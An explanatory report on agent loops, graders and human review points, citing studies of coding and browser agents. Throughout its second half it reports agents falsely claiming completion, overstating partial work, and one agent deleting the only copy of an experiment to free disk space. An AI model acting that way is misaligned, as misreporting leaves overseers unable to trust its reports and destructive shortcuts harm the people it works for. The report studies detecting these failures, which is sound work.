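# Human review and automated checks in AI agent loops: what they catch and how they fail unnoticed

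## Agent loops, automated graders and points of human review

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to open files, run commands, query a database or send a message. It chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. An agent loop is a program that lets the agent act, checks the result and repeats until it reaches a stopping condition. *Loop engineering* (2026), from the team behind Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, gives almost the same definition, describing loops as agents repeating cycles of work "until a stop condition is met". Some loops finish within a minute, while others run for hours with nobody watching.

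A run leaves a transcript, a record of what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. It also leaves a world state, the actual condition of the files, databases or services the agent was meant to change. The transcript may not match the world state.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a small online shop lets an agent loop work through twelve bug reports overnight. In one, a customer complains that a discount code counts twice if you go back from the payment page and try again. Before going home, a developer wrote the loop's goal, which is to propose a code change for every report, with the whole test suite passing and no existing test altered.

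In the action step, the agent reads the report, searches the code for the discount calculation and edits it. In the observation step, the loop runs the tests and collects their output. A grader, meaning anything that automatically scores or accepts a result, then compares that output with the goal. If a test fails because the edit broke gift vouchers, the error message goes back to the agent, which corrects its edit, and the tests run again. Once they all pass, the loop opens a pull request (a proposed change that other developers can inspect before it enters the main code) and takes up the next report. By morning there are eleven pull requests and a note about one bug that the agent could not reproduce.

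*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) calls the same four stages execute, observe, compare and correct, and emphasizes observation most. The checker should observe the work through a different process from the one that produced it, because many faults cannot be detected from within the original process. Dastidar's own example is an agent that edits spreadsheets for the company Leni. The software library that writes the formulas does not calculate them, so it cannot give the agent the values that the cells will show. Leni's loop therefore recalculates the workbook in a separate program, reads the values back and has a small model compare them with the task. After a correction, the loop observes again before accepting the result.

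An agent loop can stop before the work is done. The `/goal` command in Claude Code lets a user set a condition that the agent keeps working towards. According to Anthropic's documentation, a small, fast model reads the conversation after each turn and returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. If the verdict is "not yet met", the model also gives a reason, which guides the next turn. The program also halts the loop if the agent goes several turns without using any tool. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a command of the same name, and OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* lists success, a pause, a budget limit and a blocker that needs the user among the things that can end a run. OpenAI warns that reaching the budget limit is not the same as completing the objective. In the shop, the machine is idle whether the budget ran out at three in the morning or the list was empty at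 five, so the morning summary has to show the developer which happened.

Claude Code and Codex also differ in which model declares the goal complete. Claude Code uses a separate model, which cannot run commands or open files and so relies on what the agent has shown in the conversation. In Codex, the working model marks its own goal complete, under instructions to first compare the objective with concrete evidence such as test results, logs or changed files. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, about the release that introduced the command, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) judged that the feature consists mainly of prompts that the program inserts at the end of a turn. If he is right, Codex mostly instructs the agent to check the evidence rather than forcing it to.

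Either way, much depends on how the developer words the goal. OpenAI's *Prompting* guide notes that the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criterion, so a vague goal both misdirects the work and weakens the check. Anthropic recommends including a measurable end state, a stated way of proving it, and any constraint that must hold along the way. The shop's ban on altering existing tests is one such constraint. Without it, an agent could make a failing test pass by editing the test.

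### What code, model judges and people can check

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, sorts graders into code, models and people. In this report, "grader" alone means an automatic one. Code graders include tests, programs that scan source code for known faults, and scripts that check whether a record exists in a database. They are fast, cheap to run, and give the same answer every time. They suit software unusually well, because judging software is largely a matter of checking whether the program runs and the tests pass. But they check only what somebody thought to write down. If nobody at the shop wrote a test for going back from the payment page, every test can pass while the discount still counts twice.

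A model judge is a language model used as a grader. It can compare the bug report with the code change and detect that the fix handles percentage discounts but not fixed amounts, a gap that existing tests may not cover. Anthropic lists several drawbacks of model judges. They cost more than code-based graders, can return different verdicts on the same work, and need calibration against human graders. Cost is often the smaller concern, and for `/goal`, Anthropic describes the judge's cost as typically negligible compared with that of the agent's own turns.

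The choice of judging model seems to matter. In a preliminary trial, Dastidar moved the comparison stage from Leni's small trained verifier back to the large model that had written the spreadsheet, and the loop corrected two failing tasks instead of six. These counts are small and come from a vendor testing its own product, but they are consistent with Anthropic's advice to use a second agent for code review, on the ground that a reviewer with fresh context is less biased.

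Teams still calibrate model judges against human judgment. A developer can open the shop, apply the discount code, press the back button and check the price, but that might take ten minutes, and there are eleven pull requests. Anthropic's guide rates human grading highest in quality but describes it as slow, expensive and often dependent on experts. It recommends code-based graders where possible, model judges where necessary or where flexibility helps, and human graders sparingly, as additional validation.

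### Where a person can stand

A person can enter the loop at four points. A point is a human gate if the loop cannot continue, or a result cannot be used, until that person approves.

The earliest point of human review is the plan. Claude Code's Ultraplan feature, for instance, drafts a plan that the user reviews and comments on in a web editor before anything runs. The shop's developer could read at half past ten how the agent plans to handle each report, and strike out the step that would rewrite the payment code. A wrong direction is easiest to correct at this point, but the edits that follow can still be wrong even if the plan is sound.

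A permission prompt asks for approval of a single action, such as one shell command. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation pairs a sandbox, which limits what the agent can touch, with an approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before any tool call that the user's settings do not already allow. A permission prompt can stop a destructive command before it runs, which no later review can do. But it shows the approver only one command at a time, and an unattended loop that asks at 11:05 p.m. waits until somebody comes in. Reviewers also pay less attention as requests pile up, a problem known as approval fatigue.

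The third place for human review is the finished result, such as the pull request waiting in the morning. *Human Review Checkpoint*, a documentation page for the agent-testing tool AgentV, puts the reviewer between automated scoring and the next round of changes, to look for scores that don't match the agent's behaviour. One of its sample notes describes rewritten code that passes its tests but contains a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order. The page recommends skipping this review on routine runs that need only a pass or a fail, which saves time but leaves those runs entirely to the graders.

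Last, a person can audit a sample after the event. Anthropic suggests reading a sample of transcripts every week, and says it does not take evaluation scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. Unlike a human gate, an audit does not hold back changes until someone has reviewed them, so a bad change to the discount code might be live for six days before anyone draws it in the sample. The audit can provide an estimate of how often the other checks miss a problem, which is hard to get from the loop's own reports.

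### The four outcomes of a check

Any check that accepts or rejects work has four possible outcomes.

| | The check passes the work | The check fails the work |
|---|---|---|
| **The work is good** | Correct pass: the loop moves on | False rejection: the loop redoes finished work, and the extra attempts show in the log and on the bill |
| **The work is bad** | **False pass: the cell that nobody sees** | Correct catch: the loop tries again |

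AgentV gives everyday examples of both errors. A check that searches the output for a word passes because the word happens to appear inside something else. A model judge marks down a correct answer for unexpected phrasing.

False rejections waste effort, but they tend to attract attention. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher investigated and found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive program around the model, the score rose to 95%. A false pass gives nobody a reason to investigate, because the loop stops, the pull request shows as passing, and the report comes off the list.

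A false pass is a wrong verdict by a check, while a false success occurs when the agent reports that a task is done but the world state shows it is not. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent says "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database may hold no reservation. In the shop, the agent reports that the discount now applies once, but a customer who goes back from the payment page still gets it twice. If the test suite covers that case, a test fails and the false success goes no further; otherwise, the suite passes and the false success becomes a false pass as well. If every other signal from the loop also indicates success, with a normal running time, no errors in the log and a tidy summary, the result is a silent failure.

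Dastidar's figures allow a rough count of the errors that a check misses. On 400 spreadsheet tasks with known answers, Leni's agent finished 365 correctly, six of them only because the verification step caught and repaired an error. Adding those six to the 35 failures gives 41 workbooks that were wrong when they reached the verifier. Its catch rate, the share of bad items that a check or reviewer stops, was about 0.20, so it caught roughly eight workbooks and passed the other 33 or so as good. Leni knows about those 33 because the benchmark comes with an answer key, which a company running the same agent on its own accounts would not have.

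Dastidar also gives a formula for what a check is worth over a long task. Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets a step right, *c* the catch rate, and *r* the chance that the agent repairs an error once the check has flagged it. Let *f* be the chance that the check rejects a correct step, and *b* the chance that the needless "correction" then breaks it. The chance that a step ends up right becomes

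*p′* = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

and a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p′* to the power *n*, if the steps are independent. At *p* = 0.95 and with no check, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. Put in Leni's measured catch rate of 0.20 and repair rate of 0.75, assume that they hold at every step and that no false rejection does damage, and the figure rises to about 65%. A catch rate of 0.80 would bring it to about 82%. The check helps only when (1 − *p*)*cr* is larger than *pfb*. A grader that often rejects good work, in a loop whose agent then damages that work, can leave the results worse than no grader at all.

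### Why the question became pressing in 2025 and 2026

In each cycle of the older way of working, the user asked for a change, the agent made it and ran the tests, and the user checked the result and wrote the next prompt. OpenAI launched its command-line version of Codex in April 2025 and a web version in May. Later that year, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* presented a model tuned both for quick interactive sessions and for working independently on long, complex tasks.

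Claude Code and Codex changed quickly in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *What's new* (2026), a weekly digest of Claude Code features, dates auto mode to the week of 23 March. In this mode, a classifier handles permission prompts, letting safe actions run and blocking risky ones. Routines, which start agents in the cloud on a schedule or in response to an event, followed in the week of 13 April. Codex's command-line program gained `/goal` on 30 April, and Claude Code added its own `/goal` in the week of 11 May. OpenAI made goal mode generally available on 21 May, promising in an announcement reproduced by the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) that Codex would keep working towards a milestone "even across hours or days".

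OpenAI's guide recommends setting a goal to users who would otherwise keep typing messages like "Keep going" and "Now check the tests". Those messages were tedious, but each gave the user a chance to glance at the work. According to Anthropic, auto mode removes the prompts for each tool call, and `/goal` removes the prompts for each turn. A user who turns on both loses two regular chances to notice a problem. The documentation shows when these features became available, but not how many people used them or how closely those people kept watching.

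By the end of June, Anthropic's *Loop engineering* described stages in which a user hands over first the check, then the stopping condition, then the trigger that starts the work, and finally the prompt itself. In its example of the last stage, which is close to the shop's overnight loop, an agent checks a feedback channel for bug reports every hour and may not stop until it has sorted, acted on and answered each one. For every bug it fixes, it explores three solutions in parallel and has a model judge review them. Auto mode keeps it from pausing to ask permission, and no person takes part in real time.

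## How to recognise a loop that reports success without doing the work

In the morning, the shop's developer finds eleven pull requests whose tests all pass. If one of the fixes does not work, the agent may have edited nothing, or it may have fixed the discount and then broken it again. The summary is the same in both cases, so the developer needs to know what else to check.

### Five routes to a false success

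An agent loop can report success after a run that changes nothing. In *My AI Agent Spent $5.84 and Did Nothing*, Beni describes a task to build a dashboard for mountain cameras. After almost fifteen minutes, a notification reported the task complete, but GitHub had nothing to compare because the agent's branch (its separate line of the code) had no new commits (saved changes). The log recorded a single turn and no tool calls. An earlier run had already built the same dashboard on another branch. The command-line program had reloaded that run's session, more than seven million tokens of it, and the agent concluded from it that the dashboard was finished, which was roughly true of the other branch. Beni's own software then marked the task complete because the program had exited without crashing and its output carried no error flag, neither of which shows whether any work took place.

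A tool can also return "OK" for an action that had no effect. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that runs each of 519 tasks twice, once on a normal website and once with a deliberate fault. In one family of faults, the agent receives a success status code but the server's data doesn't change. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the false success reply, and declared the run finished at its fifth step without opening the order to check its status. It completed the same task on the unmodified website.

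Ordinary bugs have the same effect as forged replies. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies real conversations between developers and agents. In one, a user reported missing database tables, and the agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them. It then assured the user that the tables would exist before anything queried them. But the routine discarded every instruction it received because each chunk of instructions began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

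In a third kind of false success, the agent does part of the task and reports that all of it is done. Another user in the same collection wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent updated a form and the code behind it, the build passed, and the agent reported "All changes are in place". But the page also had separate inline controls for adding and editing entries, where users still had to type the domain. The build could pass without those controls being changed.

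A loop that stops early can also look finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which a customer's connection had to reach at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the agent called the function that ends the run, and the loop stopped. In a separate test with scripted tasks, the team removed a tool that the remaining step needed and assigned that step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The team made both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown, and a model might reasonably take "another system will do this" to mean that its own part is over. Even so, a loop that stops when the model reports "completed" would leave the task unfinished.

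Sometimes the agent does the work in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to update a contributor's pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main copy. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed on the previous version. Extra tests would not have exposed either mistake, because the tests and the health check gave accurate results for the code they ran on.

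Finally, an agent can undo its own work. An independent developer asked a browser agent running on Llama 3.3 70B to log in to a practice website. It entered the name and password, pressed the button, and correctly took the "Logout" link that appeared as evidence that it had logged in. Then it clicked the link, which logged it out, and cited the "Login" link that reappeared as proof of success. This happened in 34 of 89 runs, with the rate in single sessions ranging from 10% to 60% under the same settings. The developer then put three dummy links at the top of the page, so that "Logout" was no longer the first thing to click, and none of 26 runs failed this way. The agent still didn't know when to stop, but its extra click was now harmless.

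An agent can also finish its task but destroy something else along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the disk filled up during a software build, and the agent made room by deleting the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The grader scored the run as solved because it checked only the build. This was a silent failure for the experiment's owner, though not a false success, because the agent's claim to have finished was true.

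### How often agents report success after failing

Two rates measure false success, and they can differ a great deal for the same agent. The first is the share of failed runs that the agent reports as done, which shows how often failures go unreported. The second is the share of "done" reports that are false, which a loop's owner can use to judge how far to trust any single report.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, with Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 tasks in which they controlled simulated robots, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or inserting a graphics card. A scoring program judged each attempt from the physical record but did not show the agent its verdict, so the agent had to decide when it had finished. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. Because both agents succeeded most of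 the time, false claims made up a smaller share of all completion claims, 26.0% for Claude Code and 21.8% for Codex.

The agents often had images showing that they had failed. On 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues gave a fresh model judge only the final camera images that the agent had received. The judge recognized the failure behind 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, even though it used the same underlying model as Codex. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex 92.1%. In a smaller trial, the team added automatic checks so that the agent learned whether each grasp or placement had worked. The share of failures ending in a completion claim fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, and the success rate did not change. Every action can succeed while the task fails, as when a robot places every domino without dropping one but leaves them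 too far apart to topple each other.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is the most detailed study of false success in software tasks. It covers 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the benchmark tau2-bench. In each run, a simulated customer asks an agent to do something such as change a flight, return goods or repair a phone service, and a program then compares the final world state with the one the task required. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the agent's closing message. The agent claimed to have done the job in 616 of them and admitted it had not, or handed over to a person, in 753. The message was ambiguous in the remaining 361.

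False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks (the paper's introduction gives 44% to 52%), and about 6% of all 9,876 runs, including successful ones. The rate depended heavily on the model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before answering. Advani found that this chain of thought tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had.

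In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer in these tasks also controls part of the system and can see whether the phone works, so an agent may be less likely to claim a repair that the customer can immediately contradict. This result is encouraging for anyone building a loop, but it comes from one domain and 15 cases, and Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis. The labelling may also partly explain the low figure, because several of the phrases used to identify false successes concern refunds, bookings and cancellations, which seldom come up when troubleshooting a phone.

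Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out personal tasks such as paying a friend or editing a music playlist. The agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. They recorded a verdict in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (75.8%) the verdict was "success". Overall, they recorded "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success reports were false. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are more than two years old, and current agents should do better. The 75.8% also covers only part of the benchmark, because Advani left out two agent designs that never recorded "fail" and another 3,120 runs with no verdict.

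Yin and colleagues found rates in a similar range with newer models, but on websites they had deliberately made harder. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed. The forged success replies appeared in 504 runs, of which 70% failed. The forgery did not cause all of those failures, because the same six agents failed about 44% of the tasks on average on unmodified websites. The faults affected people less, lowering their first-attempt pass rate by 10 percentage points on a subset of 140 tasks, compared with an average of 22.9 points for the agents on the full set.

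The closest thing to a field measurement for everyday programming comes from Yang and colleagues, who sampled 435 work reports from sessions that developers had agreed to publish. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). Many such claims are less serious than a false report of success. For example, an agent might miscount the files it created even though the files themselves are fine.

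They also classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. The other categories were misread results, evidence credited to the wrong file or version, and faulty technical explanations. The 69.3% is a share of admitted errors, not of all reports, and it excludes overstatements that no user noticed. Users needed a median of three further messages to sort out a challenged claim, and some cases took far more.

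These studies all count how runs end, but Rahman and colleagues looked at what happens during them. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs on programming, computer-use and science tasks. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the error. One wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Coding agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because test results and error messages exposed them. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their errors but then stayed stuck. The shop's agent therefore depends on its tests to correct mistakes during a run, as well as to check the final result. If no test covers a mistake, little else in the run is likely to correct it.

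### When an agent does admit failure

The developer who recorded the login runs later ran a wider experiment, with four browser tasks, two models and twenty runs of each combination. After every run, a separate program checked the page against a success condition that the developer had set beforehand and hidden from the agent. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent reported success but the check found that it had failed.

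| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reach a set number of elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate controls that change on the page | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete elements until one is left | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

That adds up to 91 false successes in 160 runs. In five more runs, all by Mistral Small on the deletion task, the agent reached its step limit without claiming anything. No agent reported failure in any of the 160 runs. Anyone reading only the reports would have seen success on both the login task, where the agents always succeeded, and the counting task, where they almost never did.

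The exception was a test in which the developer deliberately broke the session. Halfway through the login task, the test program cleared the browser's cookies and reloaded the page, which sent the agent back to the login screen. Mistral Small then reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. So the model can report failure, at least when it is obvious on the screen, whereas a count that is off by one barely changes how the page looks.

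The developer acknowledges that a table with eight cells can support only limited conclusions. The results suggest that reliability depends on the pairing of model and task, since gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse than Mistral Small at counting and much better at deleting. But only the deletion row supports that argument because, as the developer notes, twenty runs are enough to distinguish 0 from 20 but not 12 from 14. The test program had contained five measurement errors by the time of writing, and nobody else has repeated the work. The login runs on Llama 3.3 70B can no longer be repeated because the company that hosted the model has withdrawn it. The experiment is good evidence that an agent's reports can carry no information about failure, but it gives little indication of how often that happens elsewhere.

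### Why model judges miss false successes

One possible remedy is to have a model judge the transcript. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 295 tau2-bench runs. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level, which together form a suspicion score.

The paper measures the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one false success and one genuine success at random, and let *s*₁ and *s*₀ be the suspicion scores that the judge gives them. Then

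AUROC = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

A judge that always ranks the false success as more suspicious scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. The best score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. A checklist of completion criteria did not help, and neither did an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn. Advani also gave some judges the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, which the agent had never seen. Sonnet scored 0.632 with it.

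Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident wording as evidence of completion. Among failed runs, they rated those that ended with an assurance as more complete than those that ended with an admission, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes a judge most lenient towards the runs it is there to catch. But wording cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, and the judge still missed most of the difference.

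A much simpler classifier did better. It counts words and pairs of words in the transcript, gives more weight to those that few transcripts share, and learns from labelled runs which of them tend to accompany false success. On tasks not seen in training, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. If a team reviewed only the most suspicious 10% of runs, those runs would include 72% of the false successes if the classifier chose them and 13% if the best judge did. About half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms, so Advani recommends using it to choose which runs people review, not to accept work on its own.

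Unlike the judges, the classifier had the advantage of thousands of labelled examples, from which it could learn that a phrase like "has been successfully" is a warning sign in this setting. But when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail, or the reverse, its average AUROC fell to about 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. A team would therefore have to find and label some of its own false successes before a classifier could help it find more.

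The labels came from matching text patterns in the closing message. Advani checked 200 of them by hand and agreed with 91.5%, but the method excludes the fifth of all failures that were ambiguous, which are probably the hardest to judge. The classifier may also have merely learned to reproduce the patterns, although a version trained on everything except the closing message did almost as well. Its AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the full version, when the training and test runs for both came from the same tasks.

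The AppWorld results are harder to interpret. Advani reports that the judges scored at most 0.54 and the classifier 0.95, but the judges' test set contained only false successes and honest failures. Because every run had failed, a judge that correctly rated them all as failures, with equal confidence, would score exactly 0.5. The judges' low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether they can spot a false success. The classifier's 0.95 also comes from telling false successes and honest failures apart, which an operator could do by reading the database field. The paper's case against model judges depends on the tau2-bench results.

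Yang and colleagues had better results with a newer model and a narrower question. Their detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, splits a work report into separate claims and compares each one with the record of what the agent did. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The gap suggests that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the task it is given, although the same team produced the detector's guidance and labelled the claims.

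Comparing an agent's report with the transcript won't reveal that a tool returned "OK" but did nothing, because the transcript supports the agent's claim. Finding where a run went wrong is also still difficult. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a long run, the best succeeded in 26.8% of programming runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

### Signs that a loop is idle

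A loop's owner can look for false successes without reading transcripts by comparing what the loop reports with what it leaves behind. Four signs can suggest a false success, though each can also have an innocent cause.

- The diff is empty. A diff is the line-by-line difference between the files before and after a run, and an empty one means that the agent changed none of them. The customer's bug report may have been mistaken, though, or an earlier run may have fixed the fault already, as in Beni's case. Some tasks, such as finding out why a page is slow, should not change any files. Beni now marks every run without commits as failed, which catches idle runs but would also reject an agent that rightly concluded there was nothing to fix. The agent's reason for changing nothing is something a person can check. A diff with plenty in it proves less than it seems to, since the agent that pushed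 to the wrong branch had one too.

- The grader accepts nearly everything. It may be unable to fail anything, or it may be repeating the agent's own verdict. The two agent designs that Advani left out recorded "success" 2,602 times and "fail" not once. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Park and Choi on a loop that judged its own progress and accepted stagnation as improvement. The innocent explanation is that the tasks are easy, or that the agent runs the same tests before it submits, so that its bad drafts never reach the grader. In that case the transcripts will contain failed tests followed by corrections. If they contain no failures at any stage, over dozens of varied tasks, easy work becomes harder to believe.

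- Money goes out and nothing changes. Beni's run cost more than twice as much as the one that had built the dashboard, mostly for rereading the old session. But an agent may need hours to reproduce a rare fault or read an unfamiliar codebase, and a costly run that ends in "could not reproduce" can be honest work. Spending can also continue after the job is done. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra named the right stage every time while work was under way, once they allowed for a formatting problem, but recognized that the task was complete at only 48% of the checkpoints after it had finished. A loop that waits for such a model to declare completion could go on paying for work it already has. The time of the last change to the world state helps here, because a loop that finished early will have made its changes and then gone quiet, while an idle one will have made none.

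- Measures outside the loop stay flat. The shop's agent closes bug reports every night, yet customers complain as often as before. The developer may not have released the fixes yet, or new faults may be arriving as fast as the agent repairs old ones. The measure may also be too coarse. Suppose the shop receives about sixty complaints a week and the discount fault causes three of them. Chance alone would move the weekly total by seven or eight, so even a perfect fix would not show. The developer would learn more by searching the sales records for orders in which the same code counted twice.

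## Choosing the evidence an automated check reads

The shop's sales records are better evidence than the agent's summary because the agent did not write them. Anyone who builds an automated check has to decide early on whether it will read the transcript, which includes the agent's summary, or the world state, which includes the sales records.

A check that reads the transcript is easier to set up than one that queries the shop's database, because the transcript is already in plain text and the model judge needs no database password. Claude Code's `/goal` reads the transcript. The transcript is enough if it contains the raw output of something that measured the result, such as a complete test run, and if later events can't change the answer. "All tests pass" meets both conditions, but "Customers no longer get the discount twice" meets neither, because the orders that would prove it haven't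 been placed yet.

A finished file, such as a code change or a web page, is part of the world state, but a model judge can read it as easily as a transcript. The file is enough evidence only if the judge can tell from it whether the task succeeded.

### One agent under three evaluators

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) gave one agent the same job under three different evaluators. The job was to edit a small website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator calculated visitors' chance of signing up based on whether the page had a clear button to click, the size of the page, the number of sign-up steps and the length of the text. It used the same random numbers throughout a run, so the number of sign-ups changed only when the site did. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach, and Park and Choi tested that barrier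 before every run.

In each cycle, the agent proposed a change, the evaluator accepted or rejected it, and the loop undid rejected changes. The first evaluator relied on the agent's claim that the change was an improvement. The second was a model judge, stronger than the agent, which read the complete files, the diff, the agent's summary and its own earlier verdicts. It was instructed to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. The third accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each evaluator was used in three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in all.

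The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the cycles brought none. The site started with 33.3 sign-ups. That figure and the last two columns below are averages over three runs.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that lowered sign-ups | Best sign-ups reached | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
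| Model judge | 9 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 8 | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The self-judging loop fell 19% from its best result. In its first run, the agent removed needless steps and wrote a clearer landing page, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles. It then added social proof, an email field and a customer's testimonial, all standard marketing advice. Each addition lowered sign-ups, and the run ended at 91.

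The model judge was stricter, but it still accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the useful ones. In one cycle it approved a restyled page header with a list of benefits as clean and easy to use, and sign-ups fell by 23. It also rejected two rewrites because it suspected broken links, although they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. The judge could work out the size of the page from the files, but nothing in them showed how much page size mattered to these visitors. Park and Choi therefore blame the judge's lack of information rather than its ability. Their claim that its acceptances were effectively independent of the real effect is too strong, since it accepted 63% of the useful changes and only 40% of the harmful ones. With only 18 verdicts, though, that difference is uncertain.

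A second task supports their explanation better. Success required five things that anyone could check in the files: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge made no errors on this task. The self-judging loop still did badly, and half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing. The judge had made some errors in an earlier version of this test, but they disappeared once Park and Choi stopped cutting its input short and also gave it the diff and its past verdicts. Advani's judges did poorly even with the full task specification, but they read conversations rather than finished files.

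Park and Choi also tried telling the agent only whether the simulator-based evaluator had accepted its change, without the number of sign-ups. The final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. In this small trial, most of the benefit came from rejecting bad changes, and the agent gained little from seeing the figures.

The paper is a draft reporting a pilot with one agent model and three runs per condition. The size of the effect also depends on Park and Choi's own simulator, in which many plausible edits do harm. They argue that real websites behave similarly, citing research on online experiments in which about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible did not help. The published error percentages also use a different definition of an evaluator's error from the one they had registered, which counted only accepted changes that left sign-ups exactly the same.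 Under that definition, all three evaluators would have had an error rate of zero. The new definition also counts accepted changes that lowered sign-ups, which makes sense because accepting a harmful edit is worse than accepting a useless one.

The idea for the experiment came from a real loop that ran a consumer web service for six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop evaluated its own cycles and accepted any that produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups, payments and search listings stayed at zero or flat. The agent identified the stagnation, but analysing it also counted as new analysis, so the loop continued. After the owners switched to a separate evaluator that required real results, the next cycles moved from analysis to releasing things. This is one anonymous deployment with no comparison, and Park and Choi present it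 only as motivation. The switch also changed both the evidence and the definition of progress. An evaluator that could read all the sales figures would have accepted the same 57 cycles if it had been instructed to reward analysis.

### Why looking at the evidence was not enough

Agents can check the world state themselves and still report a false success. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested this on Onedata, a service that joins storage sites run by different organizations and in which changes take time to spread between sites. In the first task, an agent had to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. A run succeeded if the target site held the expected number of bytes within 30 seconds, a condition the team set before each run. A separate program, which the agent could not see, read the state every three seconds until the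 deadline.

Seven models made eight attempts each. Of the 56 runs, 33 met the condition and 23 missed it. The team then checked which of these runs each of five different rules would have accepted. They did the same for a second task, deleting a file from every site, in which 40 runs succeeded and 16 failed.

| Rule for accepting the work | Failed copies accepted, out of 23 | Good copies not accepted, out of 33 | Failed deletions accepted, out of 16 |
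|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports completion | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No failed call and no health alarm | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model judge approves the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One reading of the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Repeated readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For copying, self-report produced false completions in 21 of the 56 runs. Reading the state at report time reduced that to one, and continuing to read it until the deadline reduced it to none. The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because the deadline rule also decided which runs had failed.

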